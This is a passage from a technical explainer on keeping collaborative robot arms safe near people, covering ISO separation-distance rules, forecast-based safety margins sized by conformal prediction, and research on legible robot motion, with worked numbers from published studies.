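The 2024 edition also adds a method for moving hazards, such as a mobile robot approaching a person. The method includes the distance the machine travels while it responds and stops, and it allows for the machine still speeding up when the sensor detects someone.

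### What a forecast could save

If a forecast shows that the person will approach at only 0.4 m/s, their travel falls from 0.64 to 0.16 metres, and the total falls from 1.00 to 0.52 metres. The other terms still add up to 0.36 metres, even if the person stands still, because they depend on the robot's speed and brakes and on the sensors. A forecast can reduce them only indirectly, for instance by prompting the robot to slow down early.

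If the person approaches at 1.6 m/s despite the forecast, the gap between them and the robot is 0.48 metres too short. With perfect position measurements, they collide about 0.21 seconds after the robot should have started to react, while the arm is still moving at 0.64 m/s. If sensor errors reach the full allowance of 0.11 metres, the arm is moving at 0.8 m/s on impact.

The same formula can work in reverse and give the highest speed at which the robot may approach a person at a given distance. Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi (2022), in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation*, derive it for steady braking:

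v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − E)) − aT − v_h

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, a is the robot's braking rate, T is its reaction time, S is the current gap and E is the sum of the three allowances. The robot in the example brakes at 3.3 m/s², which gives these limits:

| Gap | Limit if the person may approach at 1.6 m/s | Limit if the person may approach at 0.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
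| 1.00 m | 1.00 m/s | 1.76 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.70 m/s | 1.40 m/s |
| 0.52 m | 0.39 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.40 m | 0.21 m/s | 0.75 m/s |
| 0.27 m | 0 | 0.42 m/s |

At the cart table, the person and the arm are often about half a metre apart. Under the standard assumption, the arm can then move towards the person at no more than roughly 0.4 m/s, and it has to stop once the gap shrinks to 27 cm.

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola et al., 2026) shows how much this can slow a robot. In the paper's test, a simulated robot arm performed a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds, using recorded human movements. With the person's speed fixed at 1.6 m/s, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps, or about one every six minutes. One of the paper's own controllers completed 994 laps, or about one every 15 seconds.

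That controller used the person's measured speed and acceleration to calculate how small the gap would become while the robot braked. Unlike the standard version, it could also leave its planned path to go around the person, so the more accurate calculation accounts for only part of the gain. It sometimes strayed far from its path, which could be a problem in a real work cell with other equipment nearby.

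The method forecasts the person's motion only until the robot has stopped, and it assumes the person's acceleration stays constant until then. Someone who is barely moving can still lunge in that time, which would make the forecast wrong. Parma and colleagues rely on a fixed margin of 25 cm and 500 updates a second to allow for such errors.

### Performance levels

The equipment that enforces the distance can also fail, for example if a sensor freezes or a switch sticks. Safety engineers therefore grade each safety function by how often it may fail dangerously, meaning that it leaves the person unprotected. ISO 13849-1, a general standard for machine control systems, has five performance levels, from a to e. At level d, the probability of a dangerous failure per hour is between one in ten million and one in a million. At the upper end of that range, a robot that works 2,000 hours a year would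 have one dangerous failure every 500 years on average.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2 generally required level d, though a risk assessment could justify a different level. Annex C of the new edition sets a minimum level for each safety function, and Hartmann and colleagues expect this to reduce the ambiguity.

Engineers calculate a conventional safety system's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts. They can lower it by using two independent channels that check each other. Design errors don't occur at random, so engineers control them separately, by specifying what the software must do and reviewing and testing it against the specification.

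A learned predictor fits neither approach well. It can give a wrong forecast even when every component works, so component failure rates don't cover its errors. A second copy of the same network wouldn't catch these errors, because it would make the same ones. It's also hard to specify what a correct forecast is, because the person may not yet have decided what to do.

Engineers would need about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a system fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. That is over 340 years for one robot running day and night. A thousand robots could do it in about four months, but the result would apply only to similar people and tasks, and retraining the network could invalidate it.

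If a worker makes 500 reaches an hour, a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours allows one dangerous error per 500 million reaches. An experiment like the PR2 robot's 40 live trials reveals almost nothing about errors that rare.

Certifying a system that measures a person's current position is more realistic, because engineers can check its output against the true position. Svarny and colleagues had no safety-rated body tracking in 2019. By 2026, according to Parma and colleagues, certified systems that track people in real time had begun to reach the market, following a 2022 technical specification for vision-based safety sensors.

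Certifying the sensor doesn't certify the whole system, though. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a safety system for a walking robot. Engineers can evaluate its sensors and safety controller with established methods, but the robot's stopping time depends on where it is in its stride and on its balancing software, which isn't certified. The paper therefore treats its separation distance as an estimate based on the longest measured stopping time, not as a certified distance.

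### Planning with forecasts, stopping on measurements

A robot can use forecasts without making safety depend on them. One program plans the robot's movements around what the person will probably do. A separate safety controller measures the current distance between the robot and the person, and slows or stops the robot whenever the distance formula requires it. If this controller meets the required performance level on its own, the planner doesn't need certification. A bad forecast then delays the work, but the controller still enforces the minimum distance.

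The planner can take the safety controller into account. Faroni and colleagues calculate how long each path will take, including any delay from the controller slowing the robot down. Suppose a short path takes 2 seconds at full speed, but the controller would cut the robot's speed to a quarter for half the distance if a person were nearby. With the person there, the path would take 1 + 4 = 5 seconds, so a 3-second detour would be faster. If there is only a 20% chance that the person will be there, the short path takes 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 seconds on average, so the robot should take it.

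*Spatio-Temporal Avoidance of Predicted Occupancy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Flowers, Faroni and colleagues, 2023) presents STAP, a planner that also uses the timing of the person's movements. STAP divides the workspace into a 3D grid and records when some part of the person's body is predicted to be at each point. It then builds possible paths by connecting randomly chosen arm positions. If the person is predicted to be in the way of a movement, STAP delays that movement until shortly after they are due to leave, in case they are late. It also estimates how much the safety controller will slow the robot at each stage, and picks the path that reaches the goal soonest.

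Flowers and colleagues tested STAP on three tasks in which the person got in the robot's way, for example by fetching something from a shelf while the robot carried an item across. They ran each task ten times on each of three arms, one real and two simulated. A safety controller worked from the person's current position throughout. In all but one of the test conditions, STAP's paths took 47% less time on average than those of three other planners. The robot also kept a larger average distance from the person in most tests.

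Its time estimates were also better. With the faster of its two timing methods, the movements took 13% longer than planned, while two of the other planners underestimated the time, with average errors of 646% and 876%. A factory could use accurate estimates to decide which job the robot should do next.

The set-up probably favoured STAP. The safety controller was configured for an arm that could brake at only 0.1 m/s², about a thirtieth of the rate in the example above. It therefore slowed the robot near a person much more than it would have slowed an arm with better brakes, so avoiding the person saved more time. STAP also plans slowly. In the hardest task, it took about 30 seconds to find a path within 15% of the best one, so it suits repetitive work that it can plan in advance. If the person does something unexpected, another planner has to take over.

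The gains were smaller when researchers measured the whole team's work. Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people do a task with a robot that planned its movements around them and with one that always took the shortest path. The table shows how results differed with the adaptive robot.

| Measure | Change with the adaptive robot |
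|---|---|
| Time to complete the task | 5.57% less |
| Time when person and robot moved at once | 19.9% more |
| Robot's idle time | 17.3% less |
| Person's idle time | 2.96% less |
| Distance between person and robot | 15.1% more |

A better robot path does little to shorten the person's own work, which takes up part of the time for a shared task. This may be why the robot's idle time fell much more than the total time. STAP's 47% figure covers only the robot's movements, in tasks where the person was sure to get in the way. Still, the adaptive robot kept further away from Lasota and Shah's participants, who felt safer and more comfortable with it even though it finished sooner.

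When planning is kept separate from safety, better forecasts don't let the robot work any closer to the person. In the example, a robot moving at 1 m/s towards a person still has to keep a metre away. The planner can only reduce how often the two come that close. To shorten the distance, engineers have to use the forecast in the safety calculation, for example by replacing the worst-case speed with a region that has a known probability of containing the person's future position.

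## Setting the safety margin from the forecast's uncertainty

A robot that uses a forecast in its safety calculation needs a rule for how far to stay from the predicted position. It can keep clear of the reachable set, which is every position the person could occupy by a given time without exceeding a stated speed. It can obey a chance constraint, which allows a plan only if the predicted collision probability stays below a chosen limit. Or it can keep clear of a conformal region, which is sized from the forecaster's past errors to contain the true position with a chosen probability.

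### Three ways to draw the boundary

Suppose the arm needs 0.4 seconds to react and stop. In that time a hand moving at 2 m/s can travel 80 cm in any direction, so its reachable set is a ball with a radius of 80 cm, plus an allowance for measurement error. This rule needs no forecast and assumes only that no hand moves faster than 2 m/s. The drawback is that the ball covers most of a shared table.

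*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes SARA shield, a safety program for robot arms that uses reachable sets. The exact sets generally can't be computed, so the program uses larger ones that are certain to contain them. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) explains how the program checks each short step. Before the step, it computes all the space the person could occupy until the robot would have come to rest. The robot takes the step only if it can't hit the person during the step and could still stop safely afterwards. Otherwise it carries out the stop it has already checked. Because the robot starts at rest, it always has a safe stop available.

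A chance constraint lets the robot come closer where the person is unlikely to be. The rule is

P(the gap stays above its minimum throughout the plan) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the accepted risk, such as the 1% that Fisac and colleagues allowed their drone. The robot has only its own estimate of this probability, and a small error in the forecast's spread can change it a lot. Suppose the forecaster assumes that its errors towards the robot follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the robot plans to pass 30 cm away. The estimated risk is 0.13%, well within the limit. If the true standard deviation is 15 cm, the risk is 2.3%, or 17 times as high. The same mistake matters more at stricter limits, where an estimated risk of one in a million would really be about one in 1,300. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*,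 note that planners of this kind typically need strong assumptions about the errors.

A conformal region is based on the forecaster's past errors instead of an assumed curve. If 99% of its past forecasts for 0.4 seconds ahead were off by less than 20 cm, the robot keeps clear of a ball with a 20 cm radius around the forecast position. That ball has 1/64 the volume of the reachable set. The past errors can also supply the probability for a chance constraint. Liang and colleagues' planner measures the distance from a possible robot position to the forecast and compares it with every past error. If 970 of 1,000 errors were smaller than that distance, the position gets a confidence of 97%.

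### Conformal prediction, step by step

The usual version of the method has four steps:

1. Train the forecaster on one set of recordings, and keep another set, the calibration set, out of the training.
2. Run the forecaster on each calibration case and score its error, for example as the distance between the forecast and the true position.
3. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest and take number k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as the threshold. Here ε is the accepted miss rate, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
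4. Around each new forecast, draw the region of all positions whose score would not exceed the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and an accepted miss rate of 10%, k is 90, so the 90th smallest error becomes the radius. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 old ones, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*. The proof assumes nothing about the distribution of the errors or the quality of the forecaster, though a poor forecaster produces large regions. It also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new case and the old ones could swap places without changing their joint distribution.

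A single radius would give easy and hard forecasts the same margin. Many systems therefore divide each error by the forecaster's estimate of its uncertainty before ranking the errors. Suppose the threshold is nine standard deviations. A wrist forecast with a standard deviation of 3 cm then gets a radius of 27 cm. If part of the arm is hidden and the standard deviation rises to 6 cm, the radius becomes 54 cm.

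High coverage requires many calibration cases. If k is larger than N, no recorded error is large enough to serve as the threshold, and the region becomes infinite. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) states this explicitly in its version of the rule. A finite region with 99.99% coverage requires at least 9,999 calibration cases. With exactly 9,999, the largest recorded error sets the size of every region.

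Even then, 99.99% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. Feldman and colleagues point out that the true coverage with one particular set follows a Beta distribution, a standard curve for uncertain proportions. With 9,999 independent cases, the true miss rate has a 37% chance of exceeding the 0.01% target and a 14% chance of being more than double it. Independent cases are also hard to collect. A camera taking 25 images a second records 10,000 images in under seven minutes, but neighbouring images show almost the same pose.

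The coverage is also an average over movements. Suppose 99% of the forecasts are of someone standing still and never miss, and the other 1% are of sudden lunges. The forecaster can miss one lunge in a hundred and still reach 99.99% coverage. Dividing errors by the estimated uncertainty helps only if the estimate is higher for lunges.

### One joint or the whole forecast

A forecast of 13 joints at ten future moments contains 130 positions. If each position has a region with a 99.99% chance of containing the joint, the chance that at least one joint falls outside its region could be as high as 130 × 0.01% = 1.3%. The actual chance is lower if misses occur together, as they often do.

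The difference is greater at lower coverage. Hossain and colleagues calibrate SPARC to give a 95% interval for each coordinate of each joint at each moment. With 22 joints, 25 moments and three coordinates, each forecast has 1,650 intervals, and on average about 80 of them miss the true value even with perfect calibration. They also describe a variant with one region for the whole movement.

To cover a whole forecast, engineers can take the largest of the 130 scores in each calibration case and rank only those. The resulting threshold has the chosen probability of holding for all joints and moments at once, but it makes the regions larger.

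Risk also adds up along a path. Liang and colleagues show that if each check has a failure probability of at most α, a path with n checks has a failure probability of at most n × α. With 100 checks at 1% each, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Using this bound to guarantee a failure probability of at most 1% for the whole path requires a limit of 0.01% per check.

### From one check to an hour of work

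A factory robot makes far more than 100 checks. At one check every 4 milliseconds, it makes 900,000 an hour. Performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, so the average risk per check has to stay below

1 ÷ (1,000,000 × 900,000) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹²

or about one in a trillion. The 1% limit in Fisac and colleagues' planner is nine billion times as high. Their limit applies to a whole plan and successive plans overlap, so the comparison is rough, but no such adjustment would close a gap that large. Conformal prediction can't close it alone either, because coverage that high would take nearly a trillion calibration cases.

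Fortunately, most forecast errors do no harm. The person may be on the other side of the room, or the hand may leave its region on the side away from the robot. The robot may also be moving somewhere else. Thumm and colleagues therefore multiply the rate of failed forecasts by the chance that a failed forecast leads to contact:

dangerous failures per hour = checks per hour × P(forecast fails) × P(contact | forecast fails)

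A forecast fails if any joint is outside its region at any predicted moment. Contact counts as a dangerous failure if the safety program had approved the robot's movement.

### A camera system measured against the hourly limit

Thumm and colleagues built a complete system of this kind on top of SARA shield. In the main test, it used recordings from two ordinary cameras. A neural network finds 13 joints in each image and estimates the uncertainty of each position. The program then combines the two views into 3D positions and calculates their uncertainty. A transformer uses the last 50 poses (two seconds) to forecast the next ten (0.4 seconds).

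Conformal calibration then puts a ball around each forecast joint position, with a target coverage of 99.99%. SARA shield connects the balls of neighbouring joints, adds the thickness of the body part between them, and checks the result against the robot's path. Between forecast steps, the balls grow at 2 m/s from the earlier step.

The system also rejects unfamiliar images and movements, which could easily leave it without a forecast. The forecaster needs 50 poses in a row, so throwing away one image would interrupt it for two seconds. If the system threw away 5% of the images at random, it would have no forecast 92% of the time. It therefore fills each gap with the pose it had already forecast for that moment. To avoid forecasting from its own forecasts indefinitely, it accepts a new forecast only if the last three poses came from the cameras.

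Compared with requiring 50 camera poses, this reduced the share of unusable pose histories from 16.6% to 12.6% and raised the average error by 1 mm. Even so, the program accepted a new forecast only about three quarters of the time. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to reused forecasts.

They compared four ways of sizing the regions on recordings from Human3.6M. The speed-limit version starts with a calibrated region around the current pose and expands it at 2 m/s. The uncalibrated version uses the network's own uncertainty without adjusting it and assumes the network's errors follow a bell curve.

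| Rule for the region | Median volume | 95th percentile | Joint positions missed | Bound on dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit of 2 m/s | 0.686 m³ | 3.24 m³ | 0.0005% | 0.16 |
| Conformal, per joint and moment | 0.090 m³ | 0.65 m³ | 0.016% | 0.95 |
| Conformal, whole forecast | 0.413 m³ | 6.35 m³ | 0.0001% | 0.02 |
| Uncalibrated | 0.011 m³ | 0.17 m³ | 0.68% | 16,100 |

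The per-joint conformal regions had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than the speed-limit regions, equivalent to a radius of about 28 cm instead of 55 cm. The bound on dangerous failures was 9.5 per ten million hours, just under the limit for level d. This bound holds with 99.999% confidence under the conditions of the test.

Without calibration, the bound was 0.016 per hour, or one dangerous failure every 62 hours. If the errors followed a three-dimensional bell curve, a radius of 4.6 standard deviations would cover 99.99% of them. The calibrated regions had about eight times the median volume of the uncalibrated ones, so their radius was roughly twice as large. The network evidently made large errors much more often than a bell curve predicts.

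### What the hourly figure depends on

For the per-joint regions, the calculation is approximately

900,000 × 0.013 × (8.1 × 10⁻¹¹) ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷

At a failure rate of 1.3%, almost 12,000 forecasts fail every hour. The system meets the limit only because at most about one in 12 billion of these failures leads to contact.

That last figure comes from a simulation. Using the failed forecasts, Thumm and colleagues placed the person at random positions and angles within 10 metres of the robot 265 billion times, each time with the robot at a random point in a recorded pick-and-place movement. Four placements led to contact that SARA shield would not have prevented. Allowing for chance then raised the estimate about fivefold.

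With these placements, the person is in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. At the cart table, someone might be in its path nearly all the time. If the risk grows in proportion, continuous presence would raise the rate for the per-joint regions about 26-fold, to 25 dangerous failures per million hours, or one every 20 years for a robot that works 2,000 hours a year. By this rough inference, the per-joint regions would be well outside level d. The whole-forecast regions would stay inside it, at about 0.5 per million hours, but one in twenty of them has a radius of more than 1.1 metres, so the robot would often have to stop.

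Random placement also treats bad forecasts as unrelated to how close the person is to the robot. In real work, the same event may cause both. If a part slips out of the gripper and the person lunges to catch it, the forecast fails just when the person's hand is closest to the robot's arm.

The evidence about people is also limited. All the test recordings show one person, and the calibration set is half of the recordings of one other person. The per-joint regions missed 0.016% of positions against a target of 0.01%. That could be due to bad luck with the calibration set or a difference between the two people, and a test with one person can't distinguish these explanations. The researchers also removed every recording in which a body part moved faster than 2 m/s, because the speed-limit method assumes that this never happens. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the movements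 that give a robot the least time to react.

Processing one image took 66 milliseconds on a fast computer, and checking whether the image was unfamiliar took more than half of that time. A hand moving at 2 m/s travels 13 cm in 66 milliseconds. New images arrive every 40 milliseconds, so the program would have to run several stages in parallel to keep up. Thumm and colleagues leave guaranteed response times to future work. They tested the system on a real robot arm with a depth camera, and in every test the arm stopped before the operator could reach it.

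Finally, the system has a single channel, so one frozen camera or crashed computer could disable the protection. For level d, ISO 13849-1 requires a suitable hardware design, fault detection and measures against software errors, as well as a low enough failure rate.

### When a new margin changes the person

Conformal prediction is reliable only when new movements resemble the calibration data. The people in Human3.6M had no robot beside them. Recording people next to the robot would be better but wouldn't fully solve the problem.

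Suppose engineers calibrate the safety margin while the arm keeps a wide distance from people. People ignore the arm and reach smoothly, so the forecast errors are small and the margin calculated from them is narrow. The arm then starts passing closer to people, who hesitate or pull their hands back, and the errors grow. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. The margin determines the robot's plan, the plan affects the person's behavior, and that behavior determines the margin the robot needs.

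Binny and Dixit measured the effect with simulated vehicles that avoid each other. In one test, three vehicles all used conformal margins with a target miss rate of 10%. When the researchers calibrated the margins once, using data from vehicles driving without them, 40.4% of positions fell outside the margins.

They then repeated the cycle of driving with the current margin, measuring the errors and gradually adjusting the margin. After four rounds, the miss rate was 11.0%, or 7.1% when they also retrained the forecaster each round. The share of runs with a collision fell from 2.3% to 1.0% with repeated calibration, and to zero with retraining. Few runs had a collision even when the miss rate was 40%, which supports the point that most forecast errors are harmless.

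Calibration can also make the margin too wide. With two vehicles and a target miss rate of 15%, a single calibration gave a miss rate of 0.3%. The margin was so wide that the vehicles sometimes blocked each other, and the one using it reached its goal in 90.5% of runs instead of about 97%. Repeating the calibration doesn't always settle the margin. In the three-vehicle test without retraining, the regions began to change again when the researchers continued past four rounds.

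### Adjusting the margin after each miss

Adaptive conformal methods avoid the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. The best known comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. It keeps a working miss rate, εₜ, which it uses to choose the threshold, and updates it after every forecast:

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ × (target miss rate − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the truth fell outside the region and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a 10% target and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, which enlarges the next region, and each success raises it by 0.05 points. One miss therefore balances nine successes, and the long-run miss rate approaches 10% however the data change. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share-price volatility, and its miss rate stayed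 close to the target through the 2008 financial crisis, while the miss rate of a fixed calibration did not.

The average miss rate can take quite a long time to approach its target. With these settings, the formula guarantees that the average is within 181 ÷ T of the target after T forecasts. Guaranteeing that it is within one percentage point takes about 18,000 forecasts, or 12 minutes at 25 a second. For a target of 0.01%, guaranteeing that it is within 0.01 percentage points would take two million forecasts, or 22 hours.

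A guarantee of average coverage also doesn't control when the misses happen. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls average coverage over a data stream a weaker guarantee than the usual one. A method that drew an infinite region nine times and an empty one the tenth time would have exactly 90% coverage. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter stretches, but they translate into bounds on coverage only if the errors vary smoothly enough.

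Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) brought the method into robot planning in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*. They wanted it to handle reactions that the calibration data might not contain, such as a pedestrian stopping because a robot has come too close. They tested it on a drone avoiding a frisbee. The robot can detect a miss only once the forecast period is over, so the formal guarantee covers only forecasts one time step ahead. With a robot arm, the method might enlarge the region only after a miss in which the arm hits someone's hand.

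### Calibrating for the reaction in advance

Interaction-aware methods are designed to account for the person's reaction before the robot moves. In Huang and colleagues' method, the robot first plans as if the forecasts were exact. It then simulates how a crowd would respond to that plan, measures the forecast errors in the simulation and uses them to set the margins. It plans again with the new margins and repeats the process.

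In the tests, a robot crossed a space with ten pedestrians, all simulated. Each forecast covered five steps, or 1.25 seconds. The target of 95% coverage for each step guaranteed at least 75% coverage for all five, since five miss rates of 5% add up to 25%. The table gives the results when the robot carried out all five steps before planning again. The offline method, from *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), calibrates once on pedestrians with no robot present.

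| Method | Average coverage of all five steps | Time to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | 85% | 11.4 s |
| Adaptive, two versions | 89% and 91% | 11.6 s and 11.7 s |
| Interaction-aware, three rounds | 93% | 11.1 s |

The interaction-aware method's advantage was less clear when the robot replanned after every step. The more cautious adaptive version then had 96% coverage, compared with 90% for the interaction-aware method, although its robot took 1.6 seconds longer on average. Higher coverage didn't noticeably improve safety, since the robot reached the goal without a collision in 96% to 100% of runs with every method.

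The tests also favoured the interaction-aware method because the simulated pedestrians followed the same avoidance rule as those in the robot's own simulator. Huang and colleagues expect real people to be harder to simulate. They suggest collaborative manufacturing as a future use, but the robot would then need a simulator of how people reach around a moving arm, which is harder to build than one of people walking past each other.

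Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues don't simulate the reaction but put a limit on it. They assume that if the robot's plan changes by a certain amount, the person's path changes by at most β times as much. (This β has nothing to do with model confidence.) After each round of recorded runs, the next radius is

new radius = measured error threshold + β × change in the robot's plan

The change in the plan depends in turn on the new radius. If the plan changes by at most L for each metre of change in the radius, and κ = β × L is less than 1, a shrinking margin follows the rule

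new radius = (measured threshold + κ × old radius) ÷ (1 + κ)

Suppose the robot starts with a 2-metre radius, the recorded errors show that 0.5 metres would have been enough, and κ is 0.5. The next radius is (0.5 + 1) ÷ 1.5 = 1 metre. The extra half metre allows for the person behaving differently once the robot comes closer. The robot then records new runs with the 1-metre radius and can shrink it further if the errors stay small.

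They tested this with a simulated car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a forecaster that ignored the car. The target was 90% coverage, with 1,000 runs per round. When the program recalibrated each round without the allowance, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered once the radius stabilised. Coverage also fell to nearly zero with a single calibration. With the allowance, coverage stayed at the target throughout, and the radius settled at about 0.78 metres.

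The guarantee depends on β, which engineers would have to estimate for real people. People also don't always react in proportion to a change in the robot's motion. A slightly faster movement of the robot's arm can make someone decide to wait instead of reaching first, which changes their path completely.

The method also needs a lot of data at industrial levels of safety. To be 95% confident in each round's threshold, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues subtract a correction from the accepted miss rate. With 1,000 runs, this lowers a 10% rate to about 6%. For an accepted miss rate of 0.01%, each round needs about 150 million runs to keep the correction smaller than the rate itself. A sharper statistical formula would reduce that number, but each round would still need at least 10,000 runs.

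### What a margin rule has to include

When an arm works beside a person, the region has to cover the person's whole body from the moment the camera takes its picture until the arm has stopped, including computing time. The calibration data should come from many people working next to the same arm, at the speed and margin it will use in production. If engineers later narrow the margin or speed up the arm, they need to make new recordings and, until they have them, include an allowance for changes in how people behave.

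The robot also needs a boundary that doesn't depend on the forecast. When the input is unfamiliar or recent errors exceed the target, it can return to the reachable set, which holds however the person reacts, as long as they stay below the speed limit. Adaptive methods can help by showing that errors have increased, though they react too late to prevent the first miss.

A wide region can leave the robot with no permitted path. Huang and colleagues' robot then continues with an older plan, whose guarantee expires after 1.25 seconds. A robot arm within reach of a person should instead begin each movement only after checking a way to stop, as SARA shield requires, and should make that stop when no path is available.

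The hourly failure rate has to reflect the actual workplace. The tracking cameras can also record how long people spend in the arm's path and how often the forecast fails while they are there. If people spend much longer there than the 2.3 minutes an hour in Thumm and colleagues' test, engineers have to enlarge the regions or slow the arm down.

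## Making the robot's movement easy to read

While a robot works out which cup a person wants, the person is also working out which cup the robot will take. If the person guesses wrong, both may reach for the same cup, and if the person can't tell, they may stop and wait. The robot can help by taking a path that shows its goal early.

### Predictable and legible movement

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that predictability and legibility are different properties of a robot's movement and often conflict. Predictability is how closely the movement matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Legibility is how early and how confidently an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the movement. Researchers had often assumed that predictable movement would be enough for people to understand a robot's goal.

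Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare robot motion to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual hand but write more carefully when leaving a note that someone else has to read. Most people likewise expect a robot to reach straight for an object, but if two cups stand side by side, the first half of a straight reach looks much the same for both. An arm that bends away from the wrong cup is less predictable but more legible.

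To plan for either property, the robot needs a model of the person watching. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect efficient movement, so predictability falls as the cost of the path rises:

predictability = exp(−cost of the path)

For legibility, they assume that observers infer goals much as a robot does. With distance as the cost, the path formula gives the observer's posterior, and β reflects how directly the observer expects the robot to move. The legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the robot's true goal, with early moments counting more:

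legibility = Σ (T − t) × P(true goal | path up to t) ÷ Σ (T − t)

T is the duration of the movement and t is the time since it began. The weight, T − t, shrinks to zero at the end, when the goal is already obvious.

### The two cups from the observer's side

Suppose the robot's hand starts at (0, 0) and moves to cup B at (0.3, 0.4), while cup A stands at (−0.3, 0.4). The hand can go straight to B or swing wide of A through (0.2, 0.15). The table uses β = 10, no initial preference, and constant speeds chosen so that both movements take the same time.

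| | Straight | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Position after 0.25 m | (0.15, 0.20) | (0.20, 0.15) |
| Distance left to A | 0.492 m | 0.559 m |
| Distance left to B | 0.250 m | 0.269 m |
| Observer's probability for B | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Length of the whole path | 0.500 m | 0.519 m |
| Legibility score | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Swinging wide adds about 2 cm to the path, but the observer's probability for B reaches 90% after 19.5 cm of movement instead of 23 cm. If the arm moves at 0.4 m/s on both paths, the observer reaches that probability 0.09 seconds sooner and the arm reaches the cup 0.05 seconds later.

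Exaggerating the reach helps more when the cups are close together. If they stand 10 cm apart at the same distance in front of the robot, an observer is only 53% sure of the right cup halfway through a straight reach. A reach that passes 7.5 cm further to the side raises that to 61% and adds 2.7 cm to the path.

The wide path helps less if the observer already expects the robot to take a particular cup. In the original layout, if the stage of the task already makes cup B 90% likely, the probability of B after 0.25 m rises to 99.0% on the straight path and 99.4% on the wide one. With three cups in a row, the direct path to the middle one is the most legible, since swinging away from one neighbour means swinging towards the other.

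Dragan and Srinivasa's planner finds a legible path by starting from the most predictable one and repeatedly adjusting it to raise its legibility score. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), Dragan points out that nobody programmed the robot to exaggerate its movements, as animators do to make a character's intentions clear. The exaggeration emerged from the mathematics.

### What people saw on video

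Dragan and Srinivasa tested predictability and legibility online with 432 people. Each video showed a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human reaching for one of two objects close together. Each character had a more predictable path and a more legible one. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

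People gave correct answers sooner with the legible paths. These paths averaged 6.75 on a score that gave zero for a wrong answer and more points for an earlier correct one, compared with 5.73 for the predictable paths and 2.5 for random guessing. But the effect was small, with the type of path explaining only about 2% of the variation between people.

The predictable path matched expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. The researchers asked five more people how HERB would move and got five different answers. One thought its big hand would knock over the other object if it went straight, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formulas require a single cost function, but these observers didn't share one.

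### The limit on exaggeration

The legibility score sets no limit on how much the robot exaggerates its movement. The length of the path so far adds equally to the extra distance for every goal, so it cancels out, and only the hand's current position matters. Suppose the hand sweeps out to (0.6, 0.4), 30 cm beyond cup B. The path formula gives B a probability of 99.8% because the hand is much nearer to B than to A, but a real observer would probably think the robot was reaching for neither cup.

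Dragan and Srinivasa's own version uses squared speed instead of distance as the cost. With two goals, its score keeps rising as the hand swings farther out, so in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013) they limit the cost of the path. They call the set of permitted paths a trust region because they trust their model of the observer only within it.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the cost limit with videos of the moving dot, slowed to 28 seconds. Each of 297 people saw either the straight path or one of six legible paths, whose cost limits doubled from 10 to 320. Legibility rose as the limit increased to 40, then levelled off. They had expected it to fall at the highest limits, but most people stopped those videos near the start, before the path became strange.

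In a follow-up, 90 people watched the whole first half of a movement before answering. They were more confident, and more often right, with a limit of 40 than with the straight path or a limit of 320. At 320, they were more likely to think the robot was going for neither object. Unlike a robot with a fixed list of goals, they could consider other goals.

### Legible motion in a shared task

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) studied people working with a robot rather than watching one on video. Eighteen people prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. Each person worked with predictable, legible and functional motion. Functional motion reaches the goal without collisions but may take an odd route. The researchers chose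 the least legible of several functional paths, so this condition was close to a worst case.

The main test was the third order, when the possible cups stood close together. People identified the cup in 33% less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of 18 participants were faster with legible motion. They were slowest with functional motion. On the first order, when the cups were far apart, legible and predictable motion worked equally well.

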